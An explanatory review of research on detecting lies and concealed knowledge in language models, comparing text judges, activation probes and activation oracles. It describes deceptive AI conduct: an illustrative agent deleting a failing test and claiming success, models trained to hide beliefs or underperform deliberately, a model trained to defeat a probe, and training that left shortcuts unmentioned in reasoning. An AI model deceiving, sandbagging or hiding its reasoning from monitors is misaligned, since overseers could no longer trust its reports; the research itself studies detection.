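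Most of this research defines a lie as a statement the model believes is false when making it. This definition leaves out the intention to mislead, which is part of the word's ordinary meaning. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, cites a response that correctly placed Ankara in Turkey, announced that a deceptive answer would follow, and then placed Ankara in Luxembourg. The Luxembourg claim is a lie under this definition, although it would mislead nobody.

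### Why a test needs evidence of belief

To test a lie detector, a researcher needs examples of lies and of honest statements, which differ in whether the model believes what it says. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence.

Suppose a developer trains a model to say that the sky is green. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that the model is lying only if it still believes the sky isn't green. The training may have changed its belief, or taught it to produce the sentence as a reflex. A detector that labels the model honest is wrong if the model is lying and right if its belief has changed, but we can't tell from the detector's score which is the case.

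Wrong labels can make a good detector look mediocre. Suppose a test contains 100 honest statements and 100 statements labeled as lies, but the model believes 40 of those labeled as lies. A perfect detector would flag only the other 60, so its balanced accuracy would be (0.60 + 1.00)/2, or 0.80. A detector that flagged false statements whether or not the model believed them could score higher.

Researchers usually infer a model's belief from the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to lie, as in the MASK benchmark. This assumes that the belief stays the same when the prompt changes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Alibaba's Qwen, and then found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the plain statement probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which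 case "I am Qwen" was not a lie. Role-play similarly makes it unclear whose belief a statement expresses.

A model may also give a wrong answer because of how it reads its instructions. In an early version of one test, the user asked for a single-letter answer and said that a correct one would help to build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues doubt that it intended to deceive anyone, since it immediately admitted this, but they allow that it may have intended to deceive and lacked the skill.

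Even careful labelling leaves many doubtful cases. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) compared models' neutral answers with their answers under pressure, then had GPT-5 review the apparent lies with all the background information, which changed about 25% of the labels. Cooney and colleagues checked a later set of weapon-related questions with a model that was not trained to refuse harmful requests. Its answers disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the samples marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. If every disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of only about 0.77. The true effect could be smaller, because the tested model may believe the key's wrong answer and still lie about it.

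All such tests are also limited to lies that some method can already detect, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a way of detecting a lie. These lies may be easier to detect than the ones that matter most.

### What a judge is allowed to read

Some text judges are given more to read than others. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to repair a program that fails a test, and the agent can't do it.

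| What the judge reads | What it finds |
|---|---|
| The answer | "The program now passes all its tests." |
| The answer and the actions | The agent deleted the failing test. |
| The answer, the actions and the reasoning | "I can't fix this, so I'll delete the test and not mention it." |

A judge that reads only the answer has to rely on its own knowledge or on odd wording. Here that gives it little evidence, because the answer is true but incomplete. A judge that also sees the agent's actions can tell that the answer is misleading, but can't rule out that the agent believed the test was out of date. Reading the agent's reasoning can settle what it believed, provided the agent wrote that reasoning down and the written version reflects how it reached its decision.

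A comparison between a probe and "a text judge" means little unless the reader knows which of these judges was used. In *SynthDeception* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports that probes can detect deception and sabotage better than strong judges that see only an agent's actions.

### Four detectors

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published the broadest comparison in June 2026. They tested one text judge, two probes and a classifier that uses token probabilities.

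Their text judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the subject model's answer and reasoning, but not the system prompt, which might have contained an instruction to lie. On a scale of 0 to 10, it rated its confidence that the model had lied, and ratings of 8 or more counted as "lie". The researchers chose that cut-off by judgement rather than by fitting it to data.

The response probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. Its training data pair simple factual statements with a system prompt that calls for either honesty or deception. The researchers cut off the last five words of each statement and train the probe on the last five tokens that remain. To judge a new response, they average the probe's score over the answer's tokens, excluding any reasoning.

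To use the follow-up probe, the researcher asks "did you lie in the last message?" after the model's response, and the probe reads the hidden state where the model answers yes or no. For training, Cooney and colleagues asked models which country a famous city is in, and told each model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. Since a "no" can be honest or dishonest, the probe can't rely on the model's answer alone.

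The unrelated-questions classifier, which Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in 2023, detects lies from a model's answers to follow-up questions, without needing to examine the suspicious statement. After the model responds, the researcher asks it 50 fixed yes-or-no questions about other things and records the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" for each. A logistic regression then learns how these 50 numbers change after a lie.

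For example, with two questions, the differences might be 2.0 and −1.0 after an honest response and 1.1 and −0.2 after a lie. Subtracting the first number from the second gives −3.0 for the honest response and −1.3 for the lie, so a cut-off of −2 separates them. The method works only if lying shifts a model's later answers consistently. The model must also answer without reasoning first, so Cooney and colleagues could not use the method on models whose reasoning they couldn't switch off.

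### Where to put the cut-off

A probe gives each response a score, and researchers must choose the cut-off above which a response counts as a lie. They usually run the probe on ordinary responses unrelated to lying and set the cut-off so that it flags 1% of them. The detection rate is the share of lies that score above the cut-off.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a detection rate of at least 96% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, using Llama 3.3 70B. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The method scores a response by averaging over its tokens, so the cut-off should come from these averages. The code instead used the score that 99% of individual tokens across all the ordinary responses fell below. Setting the cut-off from the averages lowered the detection rate on one data set, made up of role-play scenarios, from 96% to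 73.2%.

An invented example shows how the pooling could make such a difference. Suppose 97 of 100 ordinary responses are 100 tokens long, with token scores between 0 and 0.3 that average about 0.1. The other three have five tokens each, and their average scores are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The pool contains 9,715 tokens, so the top 1% is about 97 tokens. At most 15 of these come from the short responses and the rest come from the long ones, so the cut-off is just under 0.3.

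That cut-off flags all three short responses, so the false-alarm rate is 3% instead of 1%. To flag only one response in 100, the cut-off must be above 0.6. With the same probe, a lie with an average score of 0.5 would count as detected under the pooled rule but as missed under the correct one.

Even when the code is right, the ordinary responses may not resemble the conversations in which someone will use the detector. Apollo Research found that its probe responded far less to ordinary text than to honest responses in scenarios involving deception, and cautions that the probe may partly detect text about deception. If so, its false-alarm rate could be well above 1% in a conversation about fraud, for example.

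Lies may also be rare. If 10 of 10,000 responses are lies, a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate wrongly flags about 100 honest responses. It also flags nearly all 10 lies if its detection rate is 96%, or about 7 if the rate is 73%. In both cases, more than nine in ten flagged responses are honest.

### Prompted lies in 31 models

To collect lies on demand, Cooney and colleagues used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then asked each question twice, once with one of 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and once with one of 64 that induce lying. The lying prompts included direct instructions, pressure and role-play, and half of them also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. This gave about 5,000 responses per model.

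Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general capability index was between 0.41 and 0.71. The table shows balanced accuracies for some of the models, including Gemma 2 9B, which had no score on that index.

| Subject model | Text judge (reads reasoning) | Response probe | Follow-up probe | Unrelated questions |
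|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The text judge was close to perfect on most recent models but close to useless on Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 9B, two older models that don't write out their reasoning before answering. It scored only 0.59 and 0.60 on two Gemma 3 models, which also don't write out their reasoning. Both probes did much better than the judge on all four models. So most of the judge's success seems to come from reading the reasoning, and part of its improvement with model capability may come from the weakest models having no reasoning to read.

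The judge's cut-off may exaggerate the contrast. A judge given only a false answer to a trivia question can't easily tell a lie from a mistake, and it might reasonably give a rating of 6 or 7, which Cooney and colleagues' rule counts as "honest". A lower cut-off might have separated lies from honest answers quite well on the older models, because nearly every false answer on this test was a lie.

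The prompts also weaken the evidence about what the model believes. A model playing a character may sincerely adopt the character's view temporarily, so Cooney and colleagues recommend using these results mainly to compare detectors.

### Models trained to lie

A model with a hidden goal would have acquired it in training, and no system prompt would tell it to lie. Researchers imitate this with "model organisms", which are models trained to hide something. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven existing families of model organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. In some cases the developers had checked only that the model behaved as intended.

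They therefore built 13 of their own from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One kind acts on a belief that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Others make up citations about AI safety, or deliberately get mathematics questions wrong when asked in English. To build each one, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and had the original model follow it on about 2,000 questions. They removed responses whose reasoning didn't clearly express the hidden belief, had GPT-5.5 make small edits to the rest, and then trained the model on them without the system prompt.

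They checked whether the belief carried over to tasks outside the training. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, one model reasoned that the user was female and chose feminine endings. The two gender models built on the newer Qwen acted on their trained belief in 78% of such tasks on average, compared with 60% for the two built on the older one. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions. This is better evidence than a denial alone, because the belief affects what the model does as well as what it says about itself.

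The models were then asked direct questions about their hidden behaviour, mixed with control questions that they should answer honestly, and the detectors judged the answers. The gender models, for example, also had to say whether they knew the user's age. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
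|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The text judge, which again read the reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models.

The cut-off explains part of the collapse. If a detector's false-alarm rate stays at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means it catches 2 × 0.52 − 0.99, or 5%, of the lies. At the same false-alarm rate, the follow-up probe catches 31%. Yet both probes have an AUROC of 0.75, so they ranked lies above honest answers about equally often. Much of the follow-up probe's lead therefore seems to come from a cut-off that happened to suit the new data better. A better cut-off would not have restored either probe to its performance on prompted lies, because an AUROC of 0.75 is still well below the 0.87 and 0.91 measured there.

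The detectors also seem to fail for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues gave the system prompts about gender to a Qwen model that had not been trained to lie, so that it told the same lies on instruction. The response probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were still near chance, at 0.50 and 0.51, so they had trouble with denials about what the model knows whether or not training had caused them. The follow-up probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training made the lies harder for it to detect. This comparison covers only one of the hidden behaviours.

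Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for a lie detector. An auditor could use it alongside other tools, where a moderate signal helps even if it partly reflects general misbehaviour. Or a developer could rely on it to claim, for instance, that a model almost certainly doesn't believe it has a certain goal. The researchers consider the first use plausible and the second far beyond what detectors can do now, and their results support this view. Even on prompted lies, the best detector other than the text judge reached only 0.91 on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models they tested.

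### The judge's advantage, and how it could disappear

The score of 0.82 overstates how well a text judge would do on trained lies in general. Cooney and colleagues kept only training examples in which the model's reasoning stated the hidden belief, then gave the judge that reasoning. This excluded models that told the same lies without reasoning about them, and a text judge is most likely to miss those lies. The researchers acknowledge this bias, which comes from the circularity in proving beliefs. If they had verified the beliefs with a probe, the test would have favoured probes.

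Smith and colleagues had warned against labeling a response deceptive only when the reasoning admits it. Any deception that the reasoning doesn't admit is then counted as honest, so a detector that responds to words such as "I should deny this" will get an excellent score even if it can detect nothing else. Smith and colleagues still accept such labels as sound for the models of 2025, which could hardly carry out a complicated deception without reasoning in writing.

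Training can weaken the link between what a model does and what it writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google's penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone relying on a judge that read the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, much of it false. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

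Silently taking a shortcut is not a lie, because the model asserts nothing. But the example is relevant to lie detection, because a judge that reads a model's reasoning also depends on the model writing openly about what it is doing. If training punishes a model for writing "I know the user is female, but I should deny it", the model may still make the denial without writing that sentence first.

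### Whether Llama can report on itself

Many earlier models trained to lie were versions of Llama 3.3 70B. When such a model denies something, it is lying only if it is aware of what it denies, so Cooney and colleagues tested how well Llama reports on itself.

The researchers asked the original Llama model, without special training, a series of yes-or-no questions about hidden goals. It answered that it had a "hidden objective" but not a "secret objective", and that it had a goal it was not meant to disclose to users. It falsely confessed on 4 of the 22 questions. On 11 questions about deliberate underperformance, it falsely confessed on 3, while Gemma 3 27B and two open-weight OpenAI models made no false confessions. When asked about the behaviours the researchers had trained into their own Qwen models, Llama claimed to have them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, compared with at most 2.5%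 for the untrained Qwen models.

Other researchers had trained a version of Llama to exploit flaws in the system that graded it, and its answers were no more consistent. It too said it had a hidden objective but denied having a secret one, and it denied having been trained to exploit such flaws. It may have been lying, or it may have been unable to report what training had done to it. In the second case, a probe that found no sign of lying would be right.

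In Llama-based tests, therefore, a low score doesn't show that a detector misses lies, and a high score may mean that it detected the trained behaviour when there was no lie. This problem is limited to questions about Llama's goals and training. It doesn't affect tests in which Llama misstates a fact it knows, such as the capital of Latvia.

### Detectors that learn one kind of lie

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) was an earlier attempt to cover many kinds of lie, both prompted and trained. According to Cooney and colleagues' summary, the response probe and the unrelated-questions classifier performed close to chance in many of its settings. Here too, one can doubt what the trained models believed, though Kretschmar and colleagues did more than most to check.

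The simplest explanation for such failures is that a detector learns the features of the lies in its training data. Hopkins and colleagues tested this on twelve kinds of pressure, from threats in a chess game to users who state a wrong opinion. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" about transcripts of their own responses. On kinds of lie that were in the training data, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new kinds it was between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking a model without fine-tuning. A detector trained on false claims of being unable to draw with text characters worked well on deliberate failures at chess, which also involve feigned inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play.

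Hopkins and colleagues also found that models detected lies better when asked about "the assistant" in a transcript than when asked about "you". This may be because a model playing a part avoids breaking character. The response format may also have contributed, since the basic question about "you" asked for a single letter, while the version about "the assistant" let the model explain its answer and then give a score from 1 to 100. But another version of the question about "you" also allowed reasoning, so format is less likely to explain the whole difference.

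More varied training data does not reliably help probes. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) reports that different kinds of deception need different probes, and that for each data set at least one specialised probe beat the standard one. When Cooney and colleagues trained the response probe on that paper's more varied examples, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy improved for some models and got much worse for others. Auditors usually don't know which kind of lie to expect, so it is hard for them to choose a suitable probe.

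### What activations add to a text judge

A probe takes little compute to run but requires access to the model's internals, so in practice it matters how much the probe adds to what a text judge already finds. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim proposed in 2025 to benchmark probes by how much a monitor that reads the text improves when it also gets access to the internals. Li, Ma and Wang took the same approach to ordinary errors.

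In the contest that EleutherAI entered, nineteen teams tried to detect lies by three subject models with 27 to 120 billion parameters and by versions of them trained to lie. Every team could use a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a text judge. EleutherAI had it answer the user's question itself, list the factual claims in the subject model's final reply, and then decide whether the reply was honest. The table shows the AUROC on the contest's two validation sets, with and without access to the subject model's internals.

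| Subject model | Iris, text only | Iris, with internals | Notus, text only | Notus, with internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.976 | 0.987 | 0.923 | 0.905 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.967 | 0.992 | 0.872 | 0.932 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.956 | 0.983 | 0.859 | 0.871 |

The average rose from 0.926 to 0.945. Most of the added information came from asking the subject model about its own responses. For every response, EleutherAI showed the model its conversation as if someone else had written it, asked whether the reply was accurate and honest, and used the probabilities of "yes" and "no". A probe of the hidden states contributed only when the conversation involved tools and the judge found no factual claims to check, so we can learn little from the gain of 0.019 about what hidden states add.

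Probes did poorly on their own. The organisers' three baseline probes, including a version of the follow-up probe, had average AUROCs between 0.565 and 0.644. When EleutherAI later tested five probes on a wider range of data sets, each did well on some and significantly worse than chance on at least one. Such a probe would mislead an auditor who didn't know when its scores would reverse.

The contest may have favoured text judges. Most of its lies were false statements about the world, such as that hydrogen has atomic number 2. A judge can catch these by checking facts, without any evidence of what the subject model believes. EleutherAI instructed its judge to call a reply deceptive if it contained any confident false claim, so the judge would also have flagged honest mistakes. This rule works when nearly all the false statements in a test are lies. It would fail on a question where the subject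 model knows more than the judge.

### A withheld answer or an unknown one

EleutherAI tested whether text judges can tell when a model falsely says "I don't know", a reply that contains no fact to check. It took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it had got wrong every time, and attached the same reply to all 120: "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Three text judges distinguished the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76.

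The judges could do this because models tend to know the same things. Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy on a question predicted whether Gemma knew the answer, with an AUROC of about 0.82. When the questions were split by whether the judge knew the answer, it detected nothing significant within either group. Ashuach and colleagues found the same agreement between models when they used one model's hidden states to predict another's errors. A method said to read withheld knowledge from hidden states has to do better than a guess based on what similar models usually know.

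Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, developed a probe for this purpose. It borrows from a police method called the Concealed Information Test, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto gives a model a multiple-choice question and records the hidden state at the last token of each option. The direction for recognition comes from a set of questions, $\mathcal{K}$, that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything:

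$$w = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{q\in\mathcal{K}}\Big(x_{q,c} - \frac{1}{k_q-1}\sum_{j\neq c} x_{q,j}\Big)$$

Here x is a hidden state, c is the correct option and k_q is the number of options in question q. This mean-difference probe compares each correct option with the wrong options for the same question. For a new question, each option's score is $r_j = x_j^\top w$, and the highest-scoring option is the one the model seems to represent as correct.

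To flag concealment, Dingeto subtracts the score of the option the model chose, ŷ, from the highest score:

$$D = \max_j r_j - r_{\hat{y}}$$

Suppose a model answers "Tallinn" when asked for the capital of Latvia. The table shows invented scores for a model that knows the correct answer and for one that doesn't.

| Option | Model that knows | Model that doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Riga | 2.1 | 0.5 |
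| Tallinn (chosen) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Vilnius | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Minsk | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Both models gave the same wrong answer, but D is 2.1 − 0.4 = 1.7 for the model that knows the right answer and 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 for the one that doesn't.

Dingeto told eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. A probe identified the correct option with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87 on questions the models knew, but only 0.28 to 0.40 on questions they didn't know (chance was 0.25). A probe that detected correct answers by their wording would have done equally well on both sets of questions. Adding the probe's direction to a wrong option's hidden states made Gemma 2 9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions, so the model makes some use of that direction.

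The harder test is to distinguish answers the model is withholding from answers it doesn't know, when it responds incorrectly in both cases. Dingeto counted a question as known only if the model, before any training to hide answers, got it right with the options in every rotated order. For three versions of Gemma 2 9B, the table compares the AUROCs of the probe, a baseline that uses only the text of the questions and options, and a detector built from the model's outputs.

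| Model | Text baseline | Outputs | Hidden states | Outputs and hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 0.517 | 0.645 | 0.718 | – |
| Answers correctly only with a password | 0.660 | 0.845 | 0.892 | 0.929 |
| Trained with "circuit breakers" to block an ability | 0.621 | 0.860 | 0.848 | 0.899 |

The last two models, built by other researchers, hid their knowledge by giving wrong answers with low confidence. Much of this concealment was detectable from their outputs, but adding hidden states still raised the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.08. Dingeto found that hidden states help most when a model conceals an answer confidently, because its outputs then look like an honest model's.

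These gains are larger than the one in EleutherAI's contest, and they come from hidden states. But the text baseline may be too weak a control. EleutherAI's figure of 0.82 came from a second model's ability to answer the question, without access to the subject model. The two studies used different questions, and EleutherAI kept only those that Gemma always or never got right, which makes the task easier. Testing a second model's knowledge of Dingeto's questions would show how much of Dingeto's signal is specific to the model under test.

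Dingeto also applied the probe to models after unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. In Gemma 2 9B, recognition of the correct answers fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions whose answers the model had never known. In models that only hid their knowledge, recognition stayed at 0.85 or above in most cases. The probe can help an auditor check whether a developer has removed knowledge or only suppressed it. But a low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is permanently gone, because other researchers have recovered some of it from unlearned models with a little more training.

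The flag for concealment requires a set of candidate answers and a copy of the model from before the training that may have taught it to hide answers. For trivia questions without options, Dingeto took the candidates from the model's own responses and separated withheld from unknown answers with an AUROC of 0.776. The method failed against a model that Dingeto trained to defeat it by hiding its recognition of the correct option. The probe's accuracy fell to its level on questions the model couldn't answer, though this model could still answer correctly when its trigger was present.

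## Second models that put activations into words

Dingeto's probe scores the options of a multiple-choice question, and like any probe, it measures only what its training labels mark. To learn something else about the same hidden state, a researcher has to collect new labels and train another probe. Alternatively, the researcher can give the hidden state to a second language model and ask about it in ordinary words. For example, they could ask whether the subject model takes "Riga is in Latvia" to be true, then ask something different, without any new training.

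### How the hidden states get in

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced this task and a training method in *LatentQA* (2024). They fine-tuned a language model on hidden states paired with questions and answers, much as developers train models to answer questions about images. We call the second model a verbalizer and reserve "activation oracle" for the more general kind that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained in *Activation Oracles* (2025).

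An activation oracle starts as a copy of the subject model. Using one takes four steps.

1. The subject model processes a text, and the researcher saves the hidden states of one or more tokens at one layer.
2. The researcher writes a prompt for the oracle. It contains the layer number, one placeholder token for each saved state, and a question such as "Is this statement true?"
3. As the oracle processes the prompt, the program adds each saved state to the oracle's own hidden state at the matching placeholder, after the second layer.
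4. In later layers, attention carries information from the placeholders to the rest of the prompt, and the oracle writes an answer.

If v is the saved state and h is the oracle's own state at the placeholder, the new state is

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The formula rescales v to the length of h, because hidden states from different layers can differ greatly in length. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. A saved state v of (0, 20) then shrinks to (0, 5), and adding it to h gives h′ = (3, 9).

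### What the oracle learns from

Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle predicts the words before or after the tokens whose states it received. Another 64,000, from Pan and colleagues' data, are questions about the subject model's system prompt, such as what tone it specifies. The remaining 336,000 are yes-or-no questions from seven data sets, including Marks and Tegmark's collection of true and false statements.

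Activation oracles were therefore trained directly to label statements, but the correct labels came from an answer key, not from evidence of what the subject model believed. Probes have the same problem. Unlike a linear probe, a verbalizer can also recover the sentence "Riga is in Estonia" from the hidden states, which is what much of its training was for, and then reject it using its own knowledge of geography. Its answer would be correct but would give no evidence of the subject model's belief.

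### Asking about a statement

A researcher could save the subject model's hidden state at the statement's full stop, before the model has received any question, and then ask the oracle "Does the model believe this statement is true?" This is closer to what we want to know than "Is this statement true?", but the oracle may treat the two alike.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the first form to test whether the subject model believed it was in an evaluation or in deployment. The researchers gave the oracle the question with the two options in both orders and averaged the differences between the options' scores. Suppose that, for a true/false question, the score for "true" minus the score for "false" is 2.0 when "true" comes first and −1.2 when "false" comes first. The oracle favours whichever option comes first, and the average of 0.4 shows only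 a weak preference for "true".

Reading the scores is safer than reading the written answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test of whether the subject model was giving in to a user's opinion, the original oracle had 0.50 accuracy but 0.83 AUROC. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence. Scoring each possible answer worked best, and asking the oracle to write a number gave no useful signal.

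If the possible answers can't be listed in advance, the researcher can sample several answers and abstain when they disagree. Bauer and colleagues did this for models that hide a secret word. Requiring at least eight of ten samples to agree raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases received an answer.

### The best results

Some of Karvonen and colleagues' strongest evidence also came from secret words. Other researchers had trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On another test, where Llama 3.3 70B followed a hidden instruction written in code, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%.

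The secret-word test largely rules out the two easy explanations. The word doesn't appear in the prompt, and the oracle was a copy of the original Gemma, so its own weights could not have revealed which word each version was trained to keep secret. But the test involved a secret word rather than a belief that some statement is true or false, and the training that created the secret may have left an unusually strong trace.

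### How well a model does without the activations

On other tests, a verbalizer may not need the hidden states. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examined six sets of questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. The verbalizer received the subject model's hidden states and a question. For comparison, an ordinary copy of the same model received the original text and the same question.

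| Method | Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' trained verbalizer | hidden states | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, an untrained verbalizer | hidden states | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary model | text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The scores are average accuracies. Since the ordinary model did at least as well, a high score on these questions can't show that a verbalizer reads anything beyond the text.

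Li and colleagues then tested whether the hidden states contain the prompt's text by training a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct prompts from their hidden states at layer 15. They gave the reconstructions to an ordinary Llama, which averaged 0.64 accuracy over the six sets, compared with 0.61 for the trained verbalizer at the same layer. A verbalizer could therefore get its whole score by recovering the prompt and answering from the knowledge in its own weights.

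Their next experiment used facts that the verbalizer had not been trained on. They fine-tuned the subject model on biographies of fictional people that gave each person's country, favourite food and four other details, and left the verbalizer unchanged. The table shows the average accuracy over the six details for Llama.

| Biographies | Trained verbalizer | Ordinary model, text only |
|---|---|---|
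| Details that fit the person's name | 33% | 15% |
| The same details, shuffled between people | 4% | 1% |
| Invented names and invented details | 0% | 0% |

The verbalizer did reasonably well only when the answer could be guessed from the name. Li and colleagues attribute at least part of its lead in the first row to its training in giving short answers. When it read the activations of a subject model that had learned the shuffled biographies, its answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones, so it was still guessing from names.

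Finally, they reversed the difference in knowledge by training the verbalizer on invented people whom the subject model had never encountered. A faithful verbalizer would have had nothing to report about these people, but this one got 27% of the details right on average. When both models had learned about the invented people, it got 24% right. Guessing accounts for some of both scores, since each detail had at most ten possible answers, but the verbalizer did no better when the subject model also had the knowledge.

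The poor results may not be entirely due to the verbalizer. Even a linear probe averaged only 25% on the subject model that had learned about these people, so that model's hidden states may not have held the facts in an easily readable form.

Karvonen and colleagues responded to an earlier version of this work with their own set of shuffled biographies. Their oracles received only the hidden states from sentences such as "My name is Maria Silva". The oracles for open-weight models got about 14% of the details right, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. Neither the text nor stereotypes about names can easily explain these scores, so the oracles must have read something that the subject models had learned.

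The subject models did far better when asked directly, answering over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly. But they were close to chance when the same questions required a yes or no, which Karvonen and colleagues take as a sign that the hidden states may not encode the facts robustly. A model that can name Maria Silva's favourite food but can't confirm it lacks the coherence that Herrmann and Levinstein expect of a belief.

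### Outside the model organisms

In March 2026, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda reported in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* that they had struggled to get useful information from the released oracles for Qwen 3. About half of the answers were too general to be wrong, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations". Others were specific but false. One answer, given while Qwen was working on a problem about melting ice cubes, was that Qwen was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

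In one experiment, the researchers gave Qwen, the subject model, either a complete problem, such as one with a swimming pool's length and width, or a version with that information missing. They then forced it to write the same neutral phrase in both cases and gave the oracle the hidden states from that phrase. When they asked the oracle whether Qwen lacked information, its answers for the two versions fell into the same category in 53 of 54 cases. This suggests that the oracle responded to the words. However, the hidden states of such a short phrase may not record that information was missing. A probe trained on the same states could have checked this.

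Another experiment covered politically sensitive facts that Qwen learned in training but hides in its answers, such as what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989. The experiment made three attempts on each of three topics, and the oracle detected censorship in five of the nine attempts with Qwen's hidden states and seven of nine without them. Nine attempts are too few to show that the hidden states made the oracle worse. The oracle was a version of Qwen that had already learned the facts, and its extra training seems to have made it more likely to state them.

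Bauer and colleagues, who include two contributors to these two reports, replied that near-chance results on tasks such as detecting sycophancy came largely from the oracle's tendency to answer "No". Their own figures of 0.50 and 0.83 fit that explanation. It less clearly explains the March result, because Jakkli and colleagues had already reported AUROCs, which ranged from 0.55 to 0.60. A tendency to answer "No" wouldn't lower those scores unless they were calculated from the written answers.

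Bauer and colleagues used better training data and hidden states from several layers to raise the oracle's score on their own collection of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They found that it still often hallucinated, and that it never outperformed a simple linear probe, even with extra training on specific tasks. They recommend oracles for complex, open-ended questions, a category that doesn't include whether a model takes a statement to be true.

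### Descriptions trained without an answer key

A newer kind of verbalizer needs no questions or labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together at Anthropic. One describes a hidden state in words, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description. Both models receive more reward when the reconstruction error is smaller. The reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the hidden states.

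This avoids training on the researcher's idea of what is true, but a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. In an artificial setting where the right descriptions were known, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that such pairs develop private codes, in which the second model relies on false wording. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the descriptions from four released pairs against the text the subject model had processed. The text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. These percentages don't measure how often descriptions of beliefs are wrong, because "the model thinks this is false" could be correct without any support in the text.

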